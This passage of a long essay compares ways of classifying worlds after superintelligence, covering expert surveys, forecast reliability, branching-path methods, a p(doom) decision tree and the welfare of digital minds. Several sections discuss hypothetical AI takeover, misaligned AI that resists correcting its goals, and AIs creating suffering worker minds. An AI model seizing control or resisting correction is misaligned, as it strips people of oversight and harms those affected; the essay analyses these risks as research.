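Nora gives "extremely good" 80%, while Omar gives 40% to "extremely good" and 40% to "extremely bad". A reader would think they disagreed strongly about what AI will do. If Nora notices that the question is about the impact on humanity, and that its example of an extremely bad outcome is human extinction, she may give the same answer as Omar, and the survey will have recorded the judgement built into its labels instead of hers.

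Conversely, two people might both assign 30% to "extremely bad", one because of a permanent dictatorship and the other because of an AI takeover. They would want governments to do different things even though their answers were identical.

The middle category, "more or less neutral", has a similar problem. It covers a world in which AI changes little, but also one in which AI cures every disease and ends democracy, if the respondent thinks the gains and losses cancel out. Malcolm S's chart of the five worlds had an empty cell for large changes of mixed value, whereas this category groups them with no change. The median probability for "neutral" was 20% in every group of researchers that Grace and colleagues compared in 2023, so the ambiguity affects a substantial share of the probability.

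The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports such a mixture in the forecasts that LEAP's experts made for several measures of wellbeing in June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100, compared with 79 now. Economic growth in rich countries would more than double, to 5% a year in 2050. But people's satisfaction with their lives, which averages 5.44 out of 10 worldwide, would hardly change by 2040. Forecasters who accept all these numbers could still disagree about whether the result is extremely good, because people live longer and have more, or neutral, because they feel no better.

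Silver's scale avoids this confusion because it measures only how much change AI causes. Asking separately whether the change is good gives one result for its size and another for its value. The institute could also ask how good AI's effects would be at each level of impact. That would show whether people expect larger changes to be more extremely good or bad, as Aaronson and Barak assume in their flowchart.

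### The case for coarse categories

Survey-makers can reply that more detailed categories would be worse. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey spent a median of about 16 minutes on it, and most had not thought deeply about the subject. If Grace and colleagues had asked them about human control, some would have thought of legal authority and others of a working off switch. If the survey had listed eight or twelve outcomes, many respondents would have been dividing small probabilities between possibilities they had never considered. "Good" and "bad" are vague, but everybody has some idea of what they mean, so thousands of respondents can answer without instruction.

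The answers are also fairly stable. The medians on the scale were the same in 2022 and 2023, although the later survey had about four times as many respondents and covered more venues. They also differed little between academia and industry. This consistency is some evidence that the sampling was sound, but it doesn't show that respondents understood the categories in the same way. If a fifth of researchers counted a kindly AI ruler as extremely bad in both years, that interpretation would affect both results equally.

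The scale is good enough for learning whether AI researchers think their field could do terrible harm, since 38% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, whatever they had in mind. It is much less help to someone who wants to know which aftermath to prepare for.

The LEAP questions also show that people who don't know each other can share finer categories as well as coarse ones. Experts and members of the public all forecast deaths, growth and life expectancy, and their answers to each question can be combined because they were forecasting the same quantity. But each question covers only a small part of the aftermath. Nobody can combine the medians from different questions into a picture of one world, because the people who expect long lives may not be the people who expect fast growth.

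### How far to trust the forecasts

RAND's review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warns that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, or how well probabilities match results. If someone gives many different events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. The review is mostly about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters of AGI have few settled predictions to check, and the problem is worse for forecasters of its aftermath, who have none because it hasn't begun.

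Grace and colleagues also found that seemingly minor changes to a question moved the answers about timing by decades. This is another reason for caution, since answers about the long-run impact could be just as sensitive. The 2023 respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of doing so in every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, though the questions also differed in other ways. The answer format mattered too. Researchers who gave probabilities for particular years put the even chance for every task 34 years away, while those who gave years for particular probabilities put it 17 years away.

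RAND's review also finds that differing definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, though people with the same information and definitions still disagree. The review itself misstates a definition when it says that Grace and colleagues' question about automating all occupations requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Language models wrote most of the review's first drafts and RAND's researchers checked them, but careless human readers could easily make the same mistake, and so could survey respondents.

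Even accurate forecasts may not help anyone decide what to do. An official who learns that a catastrophe has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular law would change that figure. RAND therefore recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies. It also advises planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on the exact percentages.

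### Better questions

A better survey would describe the worlds first and ask for judgements afterwards. For example, researchers could ask people to assume that superintelligence exists by 2050, and to divide 100% among these possibilities for the year 2100:

- No humans are alive.
- Humans are alive, but they could not reverse the most important decisions that AIs make.
- Some humans could reverse those decisions, and the rest of humanity has no way to remove them from power.
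- Some humans could reverse those decisions, and the rest of humanity could remove them from power.
- None of these descriptions fits, for instance because different regions have different arrangements.

Respondents would then rate each world from extremely bad to extremely good. Nora and Omar would give the same probabilities but different ratings, so readers could see what they disagreed about. Researchers could also use these replies to estimate answers on the old scale, but they can't tell from old-scale answers which worlds respondents had in mind.

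The second world includes both Tegmark's benevolent dictator and his zookeeper, so a respondent might want to give it several ratings. Researchers could let people rate the best and worst versions they consider likely. They would also need a separate question about whether AIs have experiences, like those in existing surveys about digital minds.

The researchers could make the answers more useful for policy by giving a random subset of respondents an extra assumption, such as a working treaty that limits the race between developers. If that group gave a lasting dictatorship a 10% chance and everyone else gave it 20%, officials would learn that experts expect the treaty to make that outcome less likely. Random assignment would also help detect wording effects, as it did for Grace and colleagues.

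Checking the forecasts would remain difficult. LEAP settles one question about AGI by checking whether more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists, and a future panel could also vote on who holds power. That would work only if its members were alive and free to answer honestly. Earlier milestones are easier to check. Researchers could ask forecasters whether, by 2030, any government will have let AIs make a class of decisions that no official can overturn, and what each answer would imply for 2100. They could then give more weight to the later forecasts of those who were right about 2030.

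## End states compared with branching paths

An end state describes the world at one moment, for example by stating who will hold power in 2100. Two forecasters can agree on the end state and still expect different futures if one thinks the arrangement will be permanent and the other expects it to collapse by 2110. To show that difference, they would have to describe paths, the events before and after 2100.

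Scenario planners originally worked with paths. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical series of events that draws attention to causes and decision points (cited in Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). Narrative forecasts such as *AI 2027* fit this definition better than most lists of worlds after superintelligence.

### What each kind of description is good for

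End states are easier to discuss than branching paths. Someone can prefer an accountable world government to a benevolent AI dictator without any opinion on how either would come about, and people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can still compare what they want afterwards. A well-described end state also gives people something to aim for or avoid. According to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described a good society that could follow it.

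Branching paths show which decisions lead to which end states. Suppose a small group rules the world through obedient AIs. It may have seized power with secretly loyal AIs, or it may have inherited the AIs from an elected government that controlled them legally. The end state is the same, but auditing AIs for secret loyalties could have prevented only the first path, while legal limits on the government would have mattered more on the second.

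Branching paths also show how one scenario can turn into another. Tegmark lists the libertarian utopia and the conquerors as separate scenarios, but he worries that the AIs in the libertarian utopia might merge or take over. The two scenarios could therefore be earlier and later stages of the same history.

### How long an end state would have to last

Tegmark's chapter covers 10,000 years, or 1,000 decades. A world with a 1% chance per decade of changing into another would last for 1,000 years on average, which sounds very stable. But its chance of lasting the whole period is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For even odds, the chance of change must be below about 0.07% per decade:

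| Chance of change per decade | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 99.3% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

No known human institution has lasted 10,000 years. The Catholic Church, Tegmark's one example of an organisation that has survived for 2,000 years, has lasted only a fifth of that time.

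The table assumes that the risk stays constant, but a regime might become safer with time, as in Forethought's idea of lock-in escape velocity. Ten periods in power, the first of ten years and each twice as long as the last, cover 10,230 years. With a 5% chance of failure in each period, the regime has a 60% chance of surviving all ten (0.95¹⁰). An author who calls a world an end state therefore needs to name a mechanism of permanence, something that makes change extremely unlikely or increasingly unlikely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought proposes several, including constitutions and treaties enforced by AGI, a single dominant power, and a lasting advantage for defenders. It also suggests:

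- **Immortality.** If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the government, police and army with copies of himself.
- **Designed successors.** A ruler who chooses the preferences of all new citizens doesn't need to watch them, because they will never want to rebel. A free society could also fix its current moral views this way.
- **Self-modification.** People make their own beliefs unshakeable, as a religious zealot might.
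- **Technological maturity.** Once people have discovered nearly everything they could discover, new inventions no longer upset the political order.

Extinction may seem the most obvious addition to the list, and over Tegmark's 10,000 years it would be about as permanent as anything could be. Over hundreds of millions of years it may be less final, though estimates on that scale are guesses. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. Even if all life on Earth died, Forethought gives aliens roughly a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe.

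Several of Tegmark's scenarios include a mechanism that would keep them in place. The gatekeeper and the benevolent dictator are superintelligences that prevent rivals, and the state in the 1984 scenario has rules that nobody can change. The egalitarian and libertarian utopias have no such mechanism, and Tegmark doubts that they would last, so they are better understood as phases than as end states.

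It is unclear whether any of these mechanisms except extinction would make an outcome permanent. Political systems have always changed, but Forethought thinks AGI could remove the usual causes of change. It compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. This explains why permanence could become possible, but doesn't show that a constitution enforced by AGI would survive thousands of years of unforeseen problems.

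An event can also have permanent effects without leading to a fixed state. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, yet which country won could still affect how good the distant future is. A society might also be stuck in a permanent cycle of boom and bust. A list of end states has no obvious place for either case.

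### Bostrom's four shapes of history

One well-known scheme already classifies futures by their course over time. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divided existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, into four classes. He defined them by what happens before and after technological maturity, when civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. On a graph of humanity's progress over time, they would look like this:

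| Class | Shape of history |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | The line stops before maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | The line continues but never reaches maturity: it levels off, collapses for good, or keeps collapsing and recovering |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them |

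The state of the world at a single moment often isn't enough to tell these classes apart. An Earth without people could result from extinction or from subsequent ruination, depending on what humanity had achieved first. A flourishing, mature civilisation looks the same whether it will last or is a century away from ruin. If civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering, one observer might see a thriving city and another might see its remains a thousand years later.

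Duration also matters in Tegmark's reversion scenario. The outcome is permanent stagnation if the survivors never get beyond medieval farming. If they rebuild after 2,000 years and go on to flourish, the reversion was a terrible setback but not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

### A tree with probabilities

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a decision tree in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "doom" means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The tree has four questions:

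1. Does transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive within a chosen period? The probability is p₁. If it doesn't arrive, economic growth continues much as before.
2. If it arrives, does it take over, so that AI makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere? The probability is p₂. Without a takeover, growth speeds up but doesn't explode.
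3. If it takes over, is it misaligned with long-run human flourishing? The probability is p₃, and a misaligned takeover leads to doom.
4. If it is aligned at first, is it unable to correct its goals as circumstances change? The probability is p₄. Such an AI leads to doom later, while one that can correct its goals brings "cornucopia", a world of enormous abundance.

Two paths therefore lead to doom, so p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If all four probabilities are one half, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%.

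The fourth question separates two worlds that look identical on the day of the takeover. An aligned AI is in charge in both, so they belong in the same cell of the grid by Druzin and colleagues, but only one of the AIs can correct its goals. If the growth the AI creates later damages the climate, or people suffer psychologically in a world that has become alien to them, the AI that can correct its goals changes course, while the other resists any change.

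Growiec and Prettner also give illustrative numbers for nine outlooks. They chose the numbers to roughly match well-known people's estimates of p(doom), but warn readers not to attribute the separate probabilities to those people. Three of the nine have similar totals but imply very different futures:

| Outlook | No transformative AI | No takeover | Doom at once | Doom later | Cornucopia | Total doom |
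|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 0% | 70% | 9% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 0% | 20% | 8% | 7.2% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

Under the second outlook, people probably keep control of transformative AI, so research on how to maintain that control would seem especially valuable. Under the third, an AI takeover is likely and usually ends well.

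In the tree, every world without a takeover counts as free of existential risk from AI, so a permanent dictatorship that relied on obedient AIs would be a benign outcome. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk is higher when these are included.

#### Does a growth explosion require an AI takeover?

Growiec and Prettner claim that human decisions would limit how much AI can speed up economic growth. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for work that AI can do and 10 for human decisions. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, and even faster AI could not bring it below 10. In their model, output can grow as fast as computers and robots accumulate, perhaps 20% to 30% a year, only if AI also takes over management, politics and military command.

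If no world can have both explosive growth and human control, scenario grids should omit any cell that combines them. Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario has a milder form of this conflict, because the people who control the AI can safely use only the technology they understand.

But the delay comes from making decisions, not from being able to overrule them. A government could let AIs run the economy, review the results once a year and keep the power to stop the AIs, which would take very little time. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition would push people to give up such checks, and that AI would soon be too far ahead for anyone to regain control. Control may well be that hard to keep, but this doesn't show that it makes growth impossible. They also say that fully automating research would be enough for an explosion, which seems to leave political and military decisions to humans.

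### Four routes to superintelligence

In Google DeepMind's June 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues classify an earlier part of the path. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. Running millions of human-level AIs at high speed might be enough, even if none of them individually surpassed a human.
- **New paradigms.** Researchers find fundamentally different designs or training methods, which are almost impossible to predict.
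- **Collectives.** Many AGIs work together as a company or a market does, and the group can do what no member could.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Progress might explode, or the gains might soon run out.

Developers could follow several of these routes at once, and progress on one could speed up the others, so a forecaster can't divide 100% probability among them. If each of the four routes either contributes or doesn't, and at least one must, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations.

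The choice of route also does not determine the aftermath. A collective could include many companies' AIs, which might produce a multipolar world, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it could also consist of copies of a single AI under central direction. They leave aside how people would fit into societies of superintelligent AIs, the question most outcome typologies start with.

Their report suggests that AI may bring a series of transformations instead of a single change. If so, "the world after superintelligence" would be several worlds in succession, and anyone writing a typology would have to say which one each scenario describes.

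### Generating paths by computer

Abdelwahed and colleagues have built software, also called Polyscene, that generates sequences of events. Morphological analysis keeps every consistent combination of values, but Polyscene keeps only those that a chain of events could produce from the present.

The analyst describes the starting situation, the events that can happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants, and limits the number of events. Polyscene then searches for stories in which the actors have reasons for what they do, the events are connected, and no contradiction arises at any step. Each story must affect something the organisation cares about and end differently from what it expects. If several stories end with the same values of the drivers, the software returns only one.

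For example, a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972 has 14 possible sequences of at most three events, including the one in which nothing happens. Polyscene returns two of them. In one, war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers' cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing country's economy grows. If a fourth event is allowed, the cartel could impose the embargo and then split, but the software rejects this sequence because a divided cartel couldn't enforce an embargo.

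Abdelwahed and colleagues then set the starting date to 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events, and compared the results with what had happened by 1 January 2026. One test covered wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Polyscene returned eight of these combinations, which together involved five of the pairs. The other tests covered disruptions to four shipping routes.

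| Test | Generated, and happened | Generated, but didn't happen | Happened, but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, Iran–US | Iran–Ukraine, Russia–US | Russia–Ukraine at the same time as either other war |
| Suez Canal | Ships diverted from December 2023 | Canal closed, no diversion | Factories stopped in January 2024 |
| Panama Canal | Some cargo diverted in 2024 | Two other outcomes | None |
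| Baltimore | Port closed and ships diverted in 2024 | Two other outcomes | None |
| Strait of Hormuz | None | Three outcomes | None |

Polyscene also generated the Suez blockage of March 2021, but the researchers didn't count it because they had used that event to set the model's thresholds.

Polyscene started with seven of the 15 pairs marked as tense or hostile, and all three pairs that fought were among them. Listing those seven would have caught every war, with four false alarms. Polyscene cut the false alarms to two by removing Russia–Israel and China–US. Five pairs picked at random would have had only a 2.2% chance of including all three wars, but that comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is because it ignores the starting labels.

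The generated paths were also less accurate than the endings. In the story that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first. In the Panama story, an obstruction blocks the canal and ships sail around South America. In reality, a drought reduced traffic, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, which wasn't in the model. The researchers scored only the endings, so these tests provide little evidence of whether the software can predict a sequence of events.

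Some of the misses came from the limit of five events. Raising it to seven added three more pairs of simultaneous wars, including Russia–Ukraine with Iran–US. It added nothing for the Suez Canal, because stopping a factory takes a longer chain of late deliveries and shrinking stocks. The researchers built the model in 2026, already knowing what had happened, and they present the comparison more as an illustration than a test.

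Nobody can yet run even this kind of test on the aftermath of superintelligence, because there is no past aftermath to compare with. The model would also be harder to write. For wars, Abdelwahed and colleagues could use a standard catalogue of political events and years of coded news reports, whereas an analyst of superintelligence would have to invent the events, and the software cannot generate any that the analyst leaves out. Researchers could test the early steps, for example by starting the model in January 2024 and checking which export controls, agreements and AI incidents it generates by the end of 2026. Success would be encouraging, although those events all involve AIs that people can still switch off.

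### What paths cost

Paths can multiply even faster than grid cells because the order of events can also vary. Five independent events can happen in 120 orders and ten in 3,628,800. Polyscene shows the analyst only one story per ending, but it still has to search through all these orders. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by asking only four questions, which keeps their tree readable but also means it leaves out misuse.

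A detailed path can also seem likelier than it is, a problem that Wright and colleagues describe for scenarios in general. Readers can also underestimate the chance of an ending because each path to it is unlikely. If 20 separate paths lead to a permanent dictatorship and each has a 2% chance, the dictatorship has a 40% chance. Ruling out one path lowers the total only to 38%. Authors who publish a single path should therefore say how likely they think its ending is by any route.

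### Using end states to choose a path

Some methods describe both end states and branching paths. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) extends a method that the game theorist Reinhard Selten devised with Amos Perlmutter for analysing crises. Experts list the actors, their aims and fears, and their options, then draw the possible sequences as trees. Each actor ranks the endings, and the analyst works backwards from them to find what each actor would choose at every earlier point.

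A simple AI race shows what a branching path adds to a list of end states. Suppose two developers each most want to race while the other pauses. Their second choice is that both pause, their third is that both race, and their last is to pause alone. One developer decides first. If it pauses, the other will race, so it races. The second developer then races rather than pause alone, and both get their third choice. A list of end states would show that both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A tree of their decisions also shows why they don't reach a joint pause, and that a binding agreement made before the first decision could change the result.

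People can also aim for an intermediate state instead of a final one. Forethought warns that attempts to design an ideal end state have a bad record, and proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a society in a good position to work out where to go next. A forum post, *why viatopia is important*, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's description of it as a state with very little existential risk, in which "many possible futures are still open to us". Whether a world meets this standard depends partly on which futures it can still reach, so a dictatorship would fail even if all its citizens were content, and a poorer, more quarrelsome world might pass.

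A viatopia also doesn't need to be nearly as durable as an end state. A society with a 1% chance of collapse per decade would almost certainly collapse within 10,000 years, but it has a 90% chance of lasting a century, which might be long enough to decide what should come next.

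## Worlds that human-centred typologies leave out

A society deciding where to go next also has to decide whose lives count. Under most of the schemes described so far, only human lives count, and a world is good if people survive, keep control and live well.

A typology can leave out a world by having no cell for it, which anyone who tries to classify that world will notice. It can also lack a variable that would separate the world from very different ones in the same cell, and readers may never notice that omission.

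### Digital minds that suffer while people thrive

Imagine that in 2080 ten billion people live long, free and prosperous lives and can switch off any AI at will. A trillion AI workers run the economy, and each has experiences as vivid as a person's. Most of those experiences are unpleasant, and owners delete each worker after a few days to make room for a newer version. This world belongs in the best cell of Druzin and colleagues' grid, because humans control the AI and it promotes human flourishing. The grid has no variable for the welfare of digital minds, which are AIs or emulated brains that may have experiences or interests of their own.

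*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how ordinary software practice, applied to digital minds, could create enormous numbers of minds that are mature from the start and could live for a very long time, but usually die young. Companies can copy a program as fast as they can supply the hardware, and they replace old versions when better ones appear.

A superintelligence could also cause such suffering without being hostile to people. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest that pain may have evolved because it is a simple way to guide behaviour, and that an AI might build worker programs that feel pain for the same reason. It might also study psychology by running simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, and then destroy the simulations. An AI programmed to care only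 about humans would have no reason to avoid either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* calls suffering of this kind "incidental", because it is a by-product of other goals, and distinguishes it from deliberate cruelty and from suffering that nobody causes.

Sotala and Gloor report one argument for optimism, that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will give up a cruel practice once a kinder one is cheaper. They answer that efficiency could also favour cruelty, for instance if anxious minds were the most productive.

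### What experts expect of digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They recruited 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey covered only computer systems that have experiences and whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. These were the median answers:

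| Statement | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create them at some point | 73% |
| They will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| They will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| They will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| They will exist by 2100 | 65% |

For some questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. A few expected this to take centuries. Welfare capacity measures how much these minds could enjoy or suffer, not which of the two they would do.

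Respondents also predicted whether the minds' total welfare would be positive or negative ten years after the first such mind. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median of 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About 20% of respondents expected a negative total. Optimists said that developers could design minds to be happy, and that happy minds might work better. Pessimists mentioned painful training, monotonous work and owners who saw the minds as mere tools.

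Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, and the answers varied widely between groups. The median for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. But a separate survey of 582 AI researchers, which they use for comparison, found similar medians for AI with subjective experience, at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The dates deserve little trust, but the disagreement about welfare suggests that a typology should treat welfare as a critical uncertainty.

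### AIs that flourish after humans are gone

Suppose the last human dies peacefully in 2300, and a civilisation of AIs then fills the galaxy with art, friendship and discovery. The grid by Druzin and colleagues has no cell for this world. A scheme with a cell for human extinction can include this world, but has no variable to distinguish it from a galaxy of machines that feel nothing.

One argument for such successors is that digital minds could get far more wellbeing from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at this a "super-beneficiary". A digital mind could need far fewer resources than a human, think thousands of times faster, and enjoy pleasures that never became boring. Anyone who thinks it important to create good new lives could regard a future without such minds as a catastrophic waste. On a simple utilitarian view, people ought to give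 these minds everything once they existed, even if humanity then perished.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom discuss, concludes instead that people have a good reason not to create super-beneficiaries if they would have a stronger claim to everything people own. One defence of this position is that morality requires making existing people happy but not creating more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this principle would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

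*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper seems to confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might benefit more than any person could, or ordinary digital minds might outnumber people. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that many small benefits to different individuals add up to one large claim.

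Some people who seem to disagree about whether AIs should succeed humans actually disagree about what those AIs would do. Grosof would welcome joyful AIs in place of humans. In a comment on the same post by Aaronson and Barak, Yudkowsky also wants to fill the galaxies with happy beings who care about one another, whether or not they are human. But he expects that an AI that acquired its goals by accident would create no such beings.

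### Humans merged with machines

A scheme that classifies outcomes by whether humans or AIs are in control has no cell for a world whose rulers are both. Such a world could arise if people started replacing damaged brain tissue with electronics and, after a century, nobody was fully biological. Some would regard this as good medical care and others as the extinction of humanity.

Preskill's cyborgs are a similar case. Tegmark includes cyborgs and uploads, but in Conn's summaries they live in the libertarian and egalitarian utopias, and no scenario is mainly about humans merging with machines.

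One argument that Caviola and Saad collected from their respondents is that if electronics gradually replaced a brain and it kept working in the same way, it would be odd for experience to fade out. On this view, uploaded people have not died, and a world of them belongs with those in which humans survive. But the survey's definition of a digital mind includes brain simulations, so a person who uploaded would move from the human population to the digital one. A typology can avoid this problem by recording separately whether today's people, or their descendants, still exist and what their bodies are made of.

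### Other animals

A prosperous, democratic world with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still have factory farms, run by robots. Most schemes would count this world as a success because they lack a variable for animals. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and they use factory farming as an example of a technology that created new suffering while serving human wishes.

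Superintelligence might end the suffering of farmed animals by making meat from cell cultures cheaper than meat from animals. It might also increase animal suffering, if an AI simulated the history of life on Earth in enough detail for the simulated animals to suffer. A typology based only on outcomes for people would leave out both changes.

### Pleasant worlds that fall far short

In another possible world, everyone is healthy, free and content, but an unbreakable rule keeps civilisation on Earth forever. This world would count as good in schemes that divide outcomes into good and bad. These schemes have no variable for how much of the possible value a world achieves.

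*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that humanity could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still end up far short of what was possible, and refers readers to William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025). Suppose, for example, that there is a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, that worlds which avoid it achieve 20% of the possible value on average, and that the others achieve none. The expected value is then 15% of the maximum. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 20%, but making the surviving worlds as good as possible would raise it to 75%.

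This calculation needs a single scale of value, and people disagree deeply about what belongs on it. It can also make a good life sound like a failure. Moorhouse, who wrote some of the essays with MacAskill, warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* against treating a world as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the maximum value. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction even if nobody in it suffered.

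Sotala and Gloor consider a near miss, in which a superintelligence gets human values mostly right but gives too much weight to some old or mistaken ones. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned such values from history and enforced them everywhere could cause more suffering than one whose goals had nothing to do with ours. A scale that ranked worlds by how closely the AI matched human values would still place this world near the top.

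### Patchworks

Grids based on who is in control also lack a cell for a world divided between humans and AIs. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes one vision of such a world, in which humanity bargains with its AI successors and accepts a limited share of the universe.

In another vision from the same post, many communities follow their own values, and anyone can leave a community they dislike. But something has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. If the enforcer could overrule everyone, this varied world would be a singleton. According to the post, it is also unclear what leaving would mean for digital minds. A mind that runs on its owner's computer would probably need the owner's help to leave.

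Sotala and Gloor describe a patchwork without that protection, in which an AI gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and imposes no rules. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. If there were ten billion planets and one owner in 100,000 was cruel, 99.999% of the planets could be pleasant. But if the other 100,000 planets had eight billion inhabitants each, 800 trillion minds would be suffering.

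Adding a "mixed" cell would help very little, because it would cover both this world and a peaceful federation with one badly run province. A better scheme would give the number and share of minds living under each arrangement.

### Worlds whose value depends on other civilisations

None of the main schemes has a variable for how a superintelligence treats other civilisations. Humans, animals and digital minds could all flourish on Earth while their superintelligence spreads through space and treats every other civilisation as an obstacle. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" may provide norms for the development of AI. People may then have both moral and self-interested reasons to create a superintelligence that respects those norms, and caring only about life on Earth may be "objectionable and unwise".

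*What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions, such as that advanced AIs and aliens would come to think alike. Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore minds from other civilisations, partly because such minds are harder to forecast. Leaving them out is sensible for most planning, but it could matter when deciding whether to fix an AI's values permanently, because an AI able to revise its values could adapt to whatever it found.

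### Adding one variable to the five worlds

The flowchart by Aaronson and Barak has two good worlds, Futurama and Singularia. Both split when an author adds the question "Do most minds fare well?", where a mind is any being that has experiences:

| World | Most minds fare well | Most minds fare badly |
|---|---|---|
| Futurama | AI tools feel nothing, or enjoy their work | AI tools suffer in huge numbers, while people think of them as software |
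| Singularia | People flourish, and so do the AIs and any minds they create | The AIs look after people by using vast numbers of worker programs that suffer |

The AIs in the Futurama scenario may or may not be sentient. Aaronson and Barak write that only "a few fringe thinkers" there treat them as sentient, but don't say whether those thinkers are right.

Suppose a forecaster gives Futurama 30% and Singularia 20%, and expects most minds to fare badly in a tenth of the Futurama worlds and two fifths of the Singularia worlds. If worlds where most minds fare badly no longer count as good, the chance of a good outcome falls from 50% to 39% (27% + 12%). Asking how most minds fare can also change a decision. A policy that moved ten percentage points of probability from Futurama to Singularia would not change the old total, but would lower the new one by three points.

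The other worlds can also split. Grosof's joyful AIs now fit in the version of Paperclipalypse where most minds fare well. If the AIs feel nothing and no animals survive, there are no minds, so the question of whether most minds fare well has no answer. In AI-Fizzle, the answer could depend mainly on animals. Anyone who thinks most animals fare badly would have to put today's world in the right-hand column.

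The wording matters too. Sotala and Gloor use "net suffering" for a world in which, at some point, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones. This is close to a "no" to the added question. They use "astronomical suffering" for a world in which the suffering of even a small fraction of the population far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. The answer for that world could still be "yes", because most minds might be happy. The survey's question is about total welfare, which can be positive even when most minds fare badly. For example, if 60 minds each score −1 and 40 each score +2, the total is +20.

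### When leaving a world out changes a decision

Authors can reasonably reply that human-centred schemes are meant to inform human decisions. Sullivan and Feldman want to know when export controls on chips will work, and the feelings of AIs have little to do with that. Some people would go further and say humans may put their own kind first, as states do with their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom take this view seriously, but point out that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

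The moral status of AIs is also in dispute. Chesterman argues that states could make AIs legal persons but should not do so at present, and warns against mistaking a system that behaves socially for one that has moral agency. This is a good argument about current law but a weaker reason to leave digital minds out of a scheme for the distant future, because their moral status is a critical uncertainty.

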